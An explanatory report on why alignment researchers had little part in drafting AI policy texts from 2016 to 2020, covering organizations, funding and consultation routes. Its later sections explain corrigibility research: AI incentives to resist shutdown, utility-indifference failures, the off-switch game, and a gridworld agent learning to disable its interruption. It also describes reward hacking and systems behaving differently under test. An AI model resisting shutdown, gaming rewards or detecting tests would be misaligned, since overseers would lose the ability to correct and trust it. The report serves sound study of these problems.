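# Why the AI alignment community had little part in drafting AI policy before 2020

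## Who the alignment community was and how AI policy texts were drafted, 2016–2020

AI alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. A small group of researchers was already working on it when, between 2016 and 2020, governments and expert groups wrote the first official texts on what makes AI trustworthy. The best known of those texts, from the European Union and the OECD (an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries), list properties that AI systems should have, such as transparency, fairness and robustness, but do not include alignment.

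Alignment researchers may have given the drafters little they could use, or the drafters may not have wanted the idea, whatever anyone offered them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who the researchers were, what the drafters were trying to write, and how an outsider could get a sentence into the text.

### Alignment and misuse

A programmer cannot write "clean floor" straight into a cleaning robot's software, so she might reward the robot whenever its camera detects no mess. The robot may then learn to throw a rug over a spill, which earns the full reward but leaves the floor dirty, even though the camera and motors work perfectly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Alex Kozak of X, the research lab formerly called Google X, mentioned cleaning robots that cover up messes in a 2016 reply to the White House. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reprinted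 parts of his reply and others in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

The National Science and Technology Council (2016), a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, described a problem very close to misalignment under another name. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* listed "goal misspecification" among the safety challenges of AI. The drafters explained that human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goals in the program may differ from the ones the programmer intended.

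Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends. A burglar who sends the cleaning robot to map a house before a break-in is misusing it, and the robot is doing exactly what its user wants. Governments know how to respond to misuse, by punishing the burglar or making the manufacturer add a password. Neither measure helps when the robot covers a spill with a rug, because nobody means any harm. Not everyone who wrote to the White House in 2016 distinguished the two problems. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as resting on the idea that machines can acquire a will of their own, though a robot can cover a spill with a rug without one. He asked officials to look at how humans wield AI "through error or malicious intent".

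Elsewhere, the 2016 plan calls for systems that "align with ethical, legal, and societal goals". Here "align" means agreeing with a society's norms, which a system can break while faithfully serving its user's intentions. Counting uses of "align" in official documents would therefore overstate how often drafters addressed alignment in the sense used in this report.

### The organizations

The alignment community consisted of a few research institutes, some company teams, and the funders and governance researchers close to them. Five of the institutes were AI-risk organizations, meaning their stated purpose included reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A sixth body, devoted to policy, operated inside one of the five.

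- Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), University of Oxford, 2005. Nick Bostrom founded it to study humanity's long-run prospects and the risks to them.
- Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), 2018. It began as a program within FHI, to study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI.
- Future of Life Institute (FLI), Boston area, 2014. It campaigns and makes grants to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.
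- Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), University of Cambridge, 2012. It studies risks that could end or cripple human civilization.
- MIRI, Berkeley, 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It did mathematical research on making very capable AI safe.
- Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), University of California, Berkeley, 2016. Stuart Russell founded it to redirect AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial to people.

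The company teams are harder to date. DeepMind opened in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015, and both had researchers publishing on safety by 2016. These researchers did technical work on how learning systems come to pursue the wrong objective and how to prevent it. The organizations overlapped a good deal. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, helped found both CSER and FLI, and FHI's Stuart Armstrong worked with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau on how to interrupt a learning system safely. Of these groups, only GovAI had AI policy as its main subject, and it did not exist when the first US plan came out.

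### What the drafters were writing

Six official texts matter most for the period. The 2016 US plan set priorities for federally funded research. So did its successor, the National Science and Technology Council's *2019 Update* (2019), which states that it recommends no regulation. The European Commission delegated the drafting to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), whose members it appointed in June 2018, according to euRobotics' *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) published by the European Commission*. The group wrote voluntary guidelines for anyone who builds or uses AI, first in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) and then in a final version, which the Commission presents in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

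The governments of the OECD's 36 member countries and six others signed its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement and standards agency, wrote *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for federal involvement in technical standards. The European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 came closest to law because it proposed binding rules for high-risk uses.

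| Text | Who drafted it | Outside input | Final version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research plan | Task force of federal officials | Public call for comments; four workshops, May–July 2016 | October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council |
| EU ethics guidelines | HLEG, 52 experts | Draft of 18 December 2018; more than 500 comments | 8 April 2019 | European Commission |
| OECD principles | More than 50 experts, then an OECD committee | Four expert meetings, September 2018 to February 2019 | 22 May 2019 | OECD |
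| US research plan, update | Select Committee on AI | Public call, September 2018; nearly 50 replies | June 2019 | National Science and Technology Council |
| US standards plan | NIST | Public call, May 2019; workshop; draft for comment | 9 August 2019 | NIST |
| EU White Paper | European Commission | Public consultation after publication | 19 February 2020 | The White Paper itself |

Outsiders had little time to contribute. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) lists 1 February 2019 as the close of the EU consultation, which left 45 days for comments, including Christmas. NIST's public call ran for thirty days, and the OECD experts finished their meetings within about half a year. An organization with few policy staff could take part only if it already had something prepared.

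The HLEG's final guidelines contain seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody supervises the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance.
4. Transparency, which includes explaining decisions and telling people that they are dealing with a machine.
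5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
6. Societal and environmental well-being, with future generations among those who should benefit.
7. Accountability, including audits and a way for people to get redress.

The OECD adopted five principles in 2019: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. NIST listed eight items related to trustworthy AI: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety and accountability. The Commission's White Paper proposed requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, plus special rules for remote biometric identification.

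Some of these come near alignment. An owner with good oversight might catch the robot with the rug, and a broad reading of "safety" could cover a system with the wrong goal. But no list requires that the system's goal be the one people intended. This may be partly because of how the drafters defined AI. The HLEG's draft glossary describes systems that act to achieve a goal "given" to them, and the OECD's 2019 definition refers to human-defined objectives. Under either definition, the goal is supplied from outside and already correct, and the open questions are about how the system pursues it. The OECD changed its definition in 2023 to allow for implicit objectives. The text governments signed in 2019 also lacked a clause, added in 2024, under which people must be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that shows undesired behaviour.

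### Four routes into a text

An idea can enter an AI policy text through a member of the drafting body, a reply to a consultation, an earlier document that the drafters copy from, or a standards committee.

A seat on the drafting body is the most direct way to influence a policy text, where outsiders can get one. They could not get one on the US task force of 2016, which was filled by federal officials. One of its two chairs, Jason Matheny, was nonetheless familiar with the subject. He was then head of the intelligence community's research agency and had published a paper titled *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007. In Europe the alignment community did have a seat, held by Tallinn as one of the 52 HLEG experts, and CSER reported that two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, had advised the group. A single member can propose wording but needs the others' consent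 to keep it, and the group toned down its draft passage on long-term risk before the final version.

Anyone can respond to a consultation. In the United States, an agency publishes a request for information, which invites written comments before it drafts a plan or rule. NIST's notice in the Federal Register (2019) appeared on 1 May 2019, listed eighteen topics and gave a deadline of 31 May. NIST promised to post every relevant comment online unedited. One topic was the standards needed for "trustworthy aspects" of AI, with accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples. Respondents could raise anything else they thought useful, but someone proposing alignment would have had to explain why it should be added, whereas privacy was already on the list. NIST published a draft in July, and more than 40 organizations commented on it, according to Inside Privacy's *AI Update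 NIST Releases Its Plan to Develop AI Standards* (2019).

The alignment community used this route early. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments in 2016, FHI replied with four "shovel ready" research topics:

- scalable oversight, or keeping a system's behaviour as intended when human feedback is rare;
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped;
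- reward hacking;
- value learning, in which a system infers what people want from evidence instead of receiving a fixed goal.

Andrew Critch of MIRI asked for scientists to be trained in a "security mindset", the habit of searching for ways a system might fail. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on systems that learn what their users want. These are proposals for research and training, and the excerpts MIRI published contain no wording that a drafter could have turned into a product requirement. Research was a large part of what the White House had asked about, though.

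The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It still called for a discipline of AI safety engineering, and for systems whose values match those of users and society, while admitting that nobody yet knew how to embed such values in machines. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the official report that followed, judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not those fears were justified. The report did recommend investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

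Copying from earlier documents may matter more than either of these, because drafters rarely write from scratch. The 2016 research plan has a passage on long-term safety and "value-alignment" that calls for work on value learning. Its footnotes on safety cite published papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and an FLI-backed list of research priorities, which suggests that the passage drew on those papers rather than on FHI's reply. The 2019 update repeats the passage word for word, although respondents to the consultation before it mostly asked for attention to other topics, including fairness, data sets and the workforce.

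The HLEG's draft, by contrast, took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. AI4People had grouped the 45 or so principles in six earlier documents, including FLI's Asilomar principles, under four headings from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be fair) and a fifth, explicability. This method favours ideas that many documents share. A specific demand from one source gets folded into a broad heading such as "do no harm", and a later drafter who works from the headings may never see it.

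One sentence in the same draft seems to be borrowed more literally. As part of human oversight, the experts required that AI systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". FHI had asked the White House in 2016 how to make learning algorithms "behave as intended when the feedback signal becomes sparse or disappears". The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, but the sentence in the draft has no footnote, and both texts may draw on the same research papers. If the sentence did come from the alignment community, at least one of the community's ideas reached a draft EU requirement without the word "alignment".

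The slowest route into policy is through standards committees. According to NIST, the United States leaves most standards to private bodies in which companies, academics and officials work towards consensus. Federal agencies contribute and may later cite the standards in regulations or purchasing contracts. The main international committee for AI was SC 42, which the standards organizations ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Committee work takes years of meetings, but it produces wording precise enough for an engineer to follow, which lists of principles usually lack.

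### Regulatory readiness

NIST warned in its plan against writing standards before there is "a critical mass of technological understanding". Regulatory readiness is a way to make that warning specific. A concept is ready to the extent that it has a definition, a test, a pass mark, and a party who must meet it. Limits on car exhaust have all four. European rules name the pollutant, prescribe a driving cycle for measuring it, cap nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars at 80 milligrams per kilometre, and hold the manufacturer responsible.

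The cleaning robot is harder to write policy for. "It does what its owner intends" is an adequate definition. An inspector could test the robot by spilling some coffee and watching, but a robot that mops up properly in front of the inspector may still use the rug to do it at home. No one has said how often it can do that before it counts as failing. The responsible party might be the company that chose the reward or the owner who gave a vague instruction.

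How ready an idea must be depends on the text it is meant for. In a research plan, the lack of a test is a reason to fund work on the idea, but in a binding rule it is nearly disqualifying. Lists of principles fall somewhere between, and the ideas in them did not have to be fully ready. NIST conceded that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was "limited", but listed eight characteristics anyway. The HLEG attached an assessment list to its guidelines, tried it out with volunteers in the second half of 2019 and issued a final version in July 2020. Developers and deployers use the list to assess themselves, so it has a responsible party and a rough test but no pass mark. Low readiness can therefore explain why alignment was missing from these lists only if alignment was less ready than the properties they included.

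### What each explanation predicts

The supply-side explanation is that drafters left alignment out because its researchers gave them little usable material. If this is right, the consultation files should include few submissions from AI-risk organizations, and most of those should contain research topics or general warnings. Fairness, transparency and the other properties that drafters did include should have had better definitions and tests than alignment did at the time. Drafters should also have used workable language on alignment whenever someone gave it to them.

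The drafter-side explanation is that drafters left alignment out because they did not want it, regardless of what they were offered. If this is right, we would expect to find alignment language that was added to drafts and later removed, and drafters who accepted other properties that had no better tests. We would also expect their stated objections to concern the subject itself, for instance that it was speculative or decades away, so better wording would have made no difference.

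Both explanations could be partly true, and each may contribute to the other. Researchers may not write if they expect drafters to reject their submissions, so the drafters' attitude can reduce the number they receive. Officials may also call a topic speculative because nobody has shown them a concrete version of it.

The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of the research plan and policy report that the White House published together in October 2016. In the plan, officials accepted value alignment as a research subject, which counts against any general hostility to the idea and fits the view that it was not ready for more. In the report, they declined to base policy on long-term concerns, arguing that the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The drafter-side explanation predicts such an objection to the subject, but a respondent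 might have answered it by naming a measure that was worth taking soon only if the fears were justified.

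## How many people and how much money were available for policy work

The simplest supply-side explanation, that hardly anyone in the alignment community was free to work on policy, was roughly true in 2016 but an exaggeration by 2019. Even then, the three groups with the clearest records had only about 15 people between them who did policy work, many of them alongside other work.

### Spending on the field, 2014–2017

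Sebastian Farquhar estimated how much organizations spent each year on work explicitly meant to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) from superintelligent machines. His figures appear in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

| Spending, $ millions | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
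| Strategy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

Strategy is the category closest to policy, but it also includes FHI's research on humanity's long-run prospects. Spending on work that a government official would recognize as policy must therefore have been less than $1.5 million in 2016, perhaps much less.

Farquhar sorted projects by reading grant abstracts and websites. Companies did not publish safety budgets, so he asked researchers how much of their time they spent on safety and multiplied the answer by about $300,000 per full-time person. For the grants that FLI awarded in 2015, he assumed that recipients spent nothing that year and 37% of the money in 2016. He called the 2017 numbers a very loose guess. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table implies about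 60%. The estimates show that the field was tiny, but they are too rough to track it closely from year to year.

Farquhar's figures also exclude people working on near-term AI policy and anyone who studied auditing, transparency or verification for reasons other than existential risk. He was measuring the alignment community, and many people outside it could have advised a drafter on AI.

Technical research did not have many staff either. MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. But the technical side was growing faster, and strategy's share of spending fell from nearly half in 2014 to under a quarter in 2016. Farquhar thought this was probably because there was no clear way to train people for non-technical work. He expected gaps in guidance for policymakers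 as a result and suggested setting up a master's or PhD course.

### Policy staff by 2019

The first dedicated team was Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which opened in 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018). GovAI grew out of that center, starting as a program in late 2017 under Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. FHI therefore had people thinking about AI strategy when it replied to the White House in 2016, but no policy team yet. Farquhar described several groups, including Dafoe's earlier one at Yale, as mostly low-paid or unpaid.

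In 2018 GovAI had five full-time researchers and one and a half project managers. In 2019 it reported seven core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators, and by 2020 those numbers had risen to nine and 21. Many of the affiliates had jobs at other universities or at companies. The core team mostly wrote research. Its 2019 publications include a survey of 2,000 Americans' attitudes to AI, a paper on whether growing investment in a conflict favors attackers or defenders, and work on export controls and China's AI strategy. One researcher, Peter Cihon, did most of the work on the joint reply to NIST that GovAI led that year. GovAI also took on Hiski Haukkala in 2019, a policy expert who had advised the president of Finland on foreign policy.

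CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) names the people behind each piece of policy advice, though CSER did not publish a count of its policy staff. Between November 2018 and April 2019, five people wrote to the UN or the EU about AI: Luke Kemp, Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zoe Cremer and Shahar Avin. Not all five belonged to CSER, because the UN advice was a joint effort with FHI. They also had plenty of other work. Avin, for example, ran scenario exercises with staff from AI companies and workshops on propaganda. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) lists Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist who had worked on biological weapons policy, as a new hire with public policy in the job title. Rios Rojas started in March 2020, and the job covered global risks in general.

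FLI had a core team of six in 2018, according to Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). When the team introduced itself in Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), three people described AI policy as a main part of their work, and a fourth, Emilia Javorsky, worked on autonomous weapons. All three had another job:

- Anthony Aguirre, who led the policy effort, was a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz.
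- Jessica Cussins Newman, the AI policy specialist, was also a research fellow at UC Berkeley and an adviser to The Future Society, another policy organization, according to Stanford HAI's *Jessica Cussins Newman*.
- Jared Brown, who handled government affairs, split his time with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank. Its director, Seth Baum, announced the appointment in *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown*. Brown had been an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, and had practical knowledge of how the federal government works.

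GovAI's seven researchers, the five authors in CSER's report and FLI's three make 15 people. That overstates how many were available for policy work, because GovAI's researchers spent most of their time on papers, but it also leaves out people at companies. Future of Life Institute (2019) listed Amanda Askell as working on AI policy at OpenAI that January, and her colleagues Jack Clark and Miles Brundage were also publishing on the subject.

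Fifteen people are too few to sit on many standards committees, but enough to answer a consultation. CSER's advice to the EU expert group had two authors. Its advice to the UN panel had four, and the panel chose it as one of five submissions to highlight from more than 150, so the community could get a hearing despite its small size. Staff numbers also do not explain the choice of topic. Belfield and Avin had time to write to the EU experts about their draft, and they used it to draw attention to recommendations on malicious use.

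### The Georgetown grant

By far the largest sum for AI policy in these years went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019 and explained why in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. That is $11 million a year, more than seven times what Farquhar thought the whole field had spent on strategy in 2016. Georgetown called CSET the country's largest center for AI and policy in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

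CSET was set up to study how emerging technologies, starting with AI, affect national and international security, and to advise governments on its findings. It also planned to train people for policy jobs. Its director, Jason Matheny, had co-chaired the task force that produced the 2016 US research plan.

Alignment was not one of CSET's stated topics. Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its program on risks from advanced AI, and justified it by citing two kinds of danger, accidents and "emergent effects". Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, used the second term for outcomes that one would not expect from looking at any single part of a system. His example was the First World War, and Open Philanthropy's were arms races and a country striking first for fear of losing its weapons. An AI system pursuing the wrong goal could reasonably count as an accident, so CSET was free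 to work on alignment. But the senior staff whom Open Philanthropy profiled came mainly from intelligence, defense, law and academic security studies, and none came from technical alignment research. Two of CSET's 2019 publications, which GovAI listed because one of its affiliates had worked on them, are about keeping AI talent in the United States and strengthening the AI workforce.

The money also came late. Georgetown announced the center at the end of February 2019. By then the EU consultation on the draft guidelines had closed and the OECD's experts had held their last meeting. The center was still hiring and had only two months before NIST called for comments.

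### Company lobbying

Google reported spending about $21 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2018, and Facebook reported nearly $13 million. FLI spent $3 million in total that year. Three quarters of it went to research projects, which left about $750,000 for conferences, outreach, nuclear safety and running costs. FLI did not list policy as a separate category.

The comparison overstates the gap on AI, because Google and Facebook were also lobbying about privacy, competition, tax and much else. Only a fraction of the $21 million can have concerned the properties of AI systems, and the reports do not give a figure for that fraction. But the total excludes Google's lobbying in Brussels and the time of employees who sat on expert groups, including the HLEG.

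This kind of money pays for steady contact with officials. A company with a permanent office in Washington can learn about a plan before the call for comments appears, send someone to every workshop and respond to each new draft. Part-time advisers cannot do that, but they can still reply to the call for comments, which is open to companies and think tanks on the same terms.

### Whether money or trained people ran short

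In 2018, 181 teams asked FLI for a total of $47 million, but it had only $2 million to give, donated by Elon Musk. It funded ten projects, two of them on governance. Dafoe's program got $276,000, and a study at Teesside University of how to get developers in an AI race to keep safety agreements got about $225,000. Together they received a quarter of the money, close to strategy's share in Farquhar's figures for 2016.

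Larger sums were available elsewhere. FHI, GovAI's parent institute, received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $200 million in grants across all its causes in 2019, according to its *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. In May 2020 it recommended another $450,000 for GovAI to pay for two visiting senior researchers and a postdoc, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*.

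Open Philanthropy seems to have had too few teams to fund. It called the CSET grant "the best chance we can expect to see for some time" to fill an important gap in advice to policymakers, and said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. These statements suggest it had no equally good alternative. Matheny said there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply", in a news article that Webiography reposted as *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024).

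Junior applicants were plentiful. GovAI's first summer fellowship drew over 250 applications for five places in 2019, and a year earlier GovAI had said that it needed more hiring capacity to keep up with demand. Few people understood both AI and government and could supervise junior staff. CSET hired most of its senior staff from security agencies and universities. One exception was its director of strategy, Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and been a research affiliate of GovAI. Hires like hers took experienced people from other organizations in the community.

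Experienced people were scarce, and money could not fix that quickly. But some of the inactivity was deliberate. Open Philanthropy listed premature regulation as a risk of the CSET grant, because the grant might draw attention to AI and it thought regulating too early could do harm. In late 2020, its program officer Luke Muehlhauser gave a more general reason in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. He wrote that few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Even Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether reaching a given policy goal would make things better or worse, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might push development towards countries with lower safety standards.

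A risk of harm can make a grant much less cost-effective. Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. On average it yields 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each, and a funder with better options will spend the money on them. Open Philanthropy left some goals unfunded for this reason, and Muehlhauser added that it still had no concrete list of intermediate goals that it believed would help.

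The community's largest funder lacked confidence that pressing for a specific rule was a good idea, and this matters more to the supply-side explanation than the number of staff. When the EU experts published their draft in December 2018, a funder could have paid two or three people to write a proposed requirement on alignment and defend it through the consultation, for a small fraction of the CSET grant. The largest funder instead paid for research, training and general advice, which could be useful whichever rules turned out to be right.

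By 2025, the field had grown to the equivalent of about 500 people working full-time on AI governance and policy, compared with about 600 on technical safety, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. The figures cover organizations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, a broader group than the three that had about 15 people on policy in 2019.

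## Corrigibility: could a regulator have required it?

A regulator in 2019 could easily have required AI products to have an off switch. A corrigible system must also not interfere with the switch and must let people correct its goals. Researchers had described this property in plain words by 2014, and FHI included one part of it, interruptibility, in the list of research topics it sent to the White House in 2016. But nobody knew how to build corrigibility into a very capable system, and the best test for it used a grid of fewer than 64 squares.

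### Why a machine might resist its off switch

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every room it cleans and always picks the action that earns the most points on average. If its owner switches it off at noon, it earns nothing all afternoon. A robot capable enough to work this out has a reason to keep the owner away from the switch, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has a similar reason to resist a change of goal. If the owner changes its scoring to reward quiet instead of clean rooms, it will clean fewer rooms, which is a loss by its current scoring.

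The argument has gaps. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system can have several goals, and one may be respect for what people want. Staying switched on might help the robot clean but conflict with that respect, so whether it resists shutdown depends on how much weight each goal has. A regulator could ban resistance without first settling how common it is, but would have to say what counts as resistance.

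### Conditions for a corrigible system

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the first detailed answer. Three of the four authors worked at MIRI and the fourth was FHI's Stuart Armstrong. MIRI had released the paper in October 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), well over a year before the White House asked for comments on AI. A corrigible system, in their account, must at least:

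- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

To make the problem manageable, "Corrigibility" considers only a shutdown button. The goal was a system that shuts down when someone presses the button, does nothing to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal job. The paper found no design that did all of this.

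Regulations often list forbidden acts, and a programmer could do the same by deducting points whenever the robot blocks its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues thought this would fail because a robot that still gains from staying on will look for methods the list does not cover, such as persuading its owner that nothing is wrong. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted to remove the robot's reason to resist, which would make the list unnecessary.

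### Utility indifference

Their main candidate came from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator guarding an AI, and noted that a clever AI would take control of the detonator. He proposed making the AI indifferent to what the guard does.

Soares and colleagues analyzed a system that takes one action, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes another. The system has two utility functions, N for normal operation and S for shutdown, each of which gives every outcome a score. The simplest design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. But the system then gains by blocking the button if shutting down scores lower than working, or by alarming people into pressing it if shutting down scores higher.

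The proposal therefore adds a correction, f, to the shutdown score:

- nobody presses the button: utility = N
- somebody presses the button: utility = S + f(a)
- f(a) = E[N, given no press and action a] − E[S, given a press and action a]

Here a is the system's first action and E means the expected score, an average weighted by probability. Suppose the robot expects 10 points from an afternoon's cleaning and 2 points for shutting down. The correction is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. The robot therefore has no reason to block the button. It will also shut down when somebody presses it, because the correction is fixed by then and only S can still vary.

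Soares and colleagues then showed two ways in which the design fails. The first involves the machines a system builds or programs. Suppose the robot is writing software for a floor polisher, and leaving out the stop command saves a little time, which raises the expected normal score from 10 to 10.1. If somebody presses the button, the polisher will keep going and wreck the house, for a shutdown score of −1,000. The correction becomes 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, which cancels the damage and brings the total back to 10.1. The robot therefore leaves out the stop command. Soares and colleagues proved that such a system will not give up any of its expected normal score, however little, to make the machines it builds or programs obey the button.

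They illustrated the other failure with a coin toss. The system scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It can instead build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the system the same score after tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, so the system builds it. A more powerful system could take wild gambles in the same way, planning to have itself shut down whenever a gamble went badly.

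"Corrigibility" suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but that the polisher problem is harder. It also leaves open what shutting down should mean for a system in the middle of constructing a building. Stopping heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and taking the building apart could keep the system running for days. The paper concludes that the field is "wide open". An EU official who looked up corrigibility in 2018 would have found that the people who introduced the idea could not yet specify it.

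### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), written at Berkeley, took a different approach. It describes a simple kind of assistance game, in which a robot tries to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

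Say the robot finds a pile of papers on the floor and considers throwing them out. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the owner wants them gone, which is worth +10, and 0.4 that she needs them, which is worth −10. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a bell curve of possible values, but two are enough to show the logic.)

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
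- Waiting for an owner who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot waits because the owner stops it only when the action would have been bad, but real owners make mistakes. If she errs with probability e, she sometimes stops the robot from throwing out papers she doesn't want and sometimes lets it throw out papers she needs. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 when e exceeds 0.4.

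That limit equals the robot's own estimate of the chance that throwing out the papers is a mistake, so the robot defers only as long as it expects the owner to be wrong less often than it would be. If the robot is instead 95% sure that she wants the papers gone, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it bypasses her if she errs more than 5% of the time. With an owner who is wrong one time in ten, the unsure robot waits and the confident one throws the papers out, although both have the same switch and instructions.

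An inspector would need to know how confident the robot is, and that number can't simply be read off a trained neural network. The robot's confidence could also change after the inspection, as it learns its owner's habits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error. In that general case, the robot's choice depends on five statistics. They would be a useful specification for someone designing a robot, but an inspector has no obvious way to measure them in a finished product.

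A regulator would not want machines that always defer, either. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The paper also shows that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to the customer, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Manufacturers would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer machines with less uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model covers a single decision in which the switch is the only source of information about what the person wants. With other sources available, a robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

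### The gridworld shutdown test

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) came closest to a compliance test. It describes a set of small grids on which a learning program moves one square at a time. One grid represents a warehouse where the program must reach a goal square through a narrow corridor. Half the time, a square in the corridor stops the program until the round ends, as a supervisor might to prevent a collision with a worker. The program can disable this interruption by taking a detour to press a button.

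The program loses a point per step and gains 50 at the goal. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if uninterrupted, and the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted program keeps losing points until the limit of 100 steps, so the direct route averages about −29. A program that maximizes its points will therefore take the detour and press the button. The designers also kept a hidden safety score that counts only the rounds without an interruption, and the direct route scores higher on it, 42 to 38.

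Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the grid. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored it, as theory predicted, but only because the team had adjusted how it recorded interrupted moves. So by the end of 2017, researchers could run a program and use the number it produced to tell whether an agent had tampered with its off switch.

A regulator could not have used that number to approve a product. The designers wrote each hidden score by hand for one grid, and they conceded that the shutdown score can fail if the program has advance information about whether it will be interrupted. A developer could also train a program on the hidden score until it passed, without making it any safer elsewhere. Leike and colleagues warned that tests of this kind can reveal a problem but cannot show that there is none. Other methods, such as inspecting a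 network's internal workings or proving its behaviour mathematically, had yet to be developed for programs of this kind. The team also mentioned the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. This can happen even with a concept that has all four parts of regulatory readiness, and a capable AI system might detect a test more easily than a car does.

### Corrigibility's readiness in 2019

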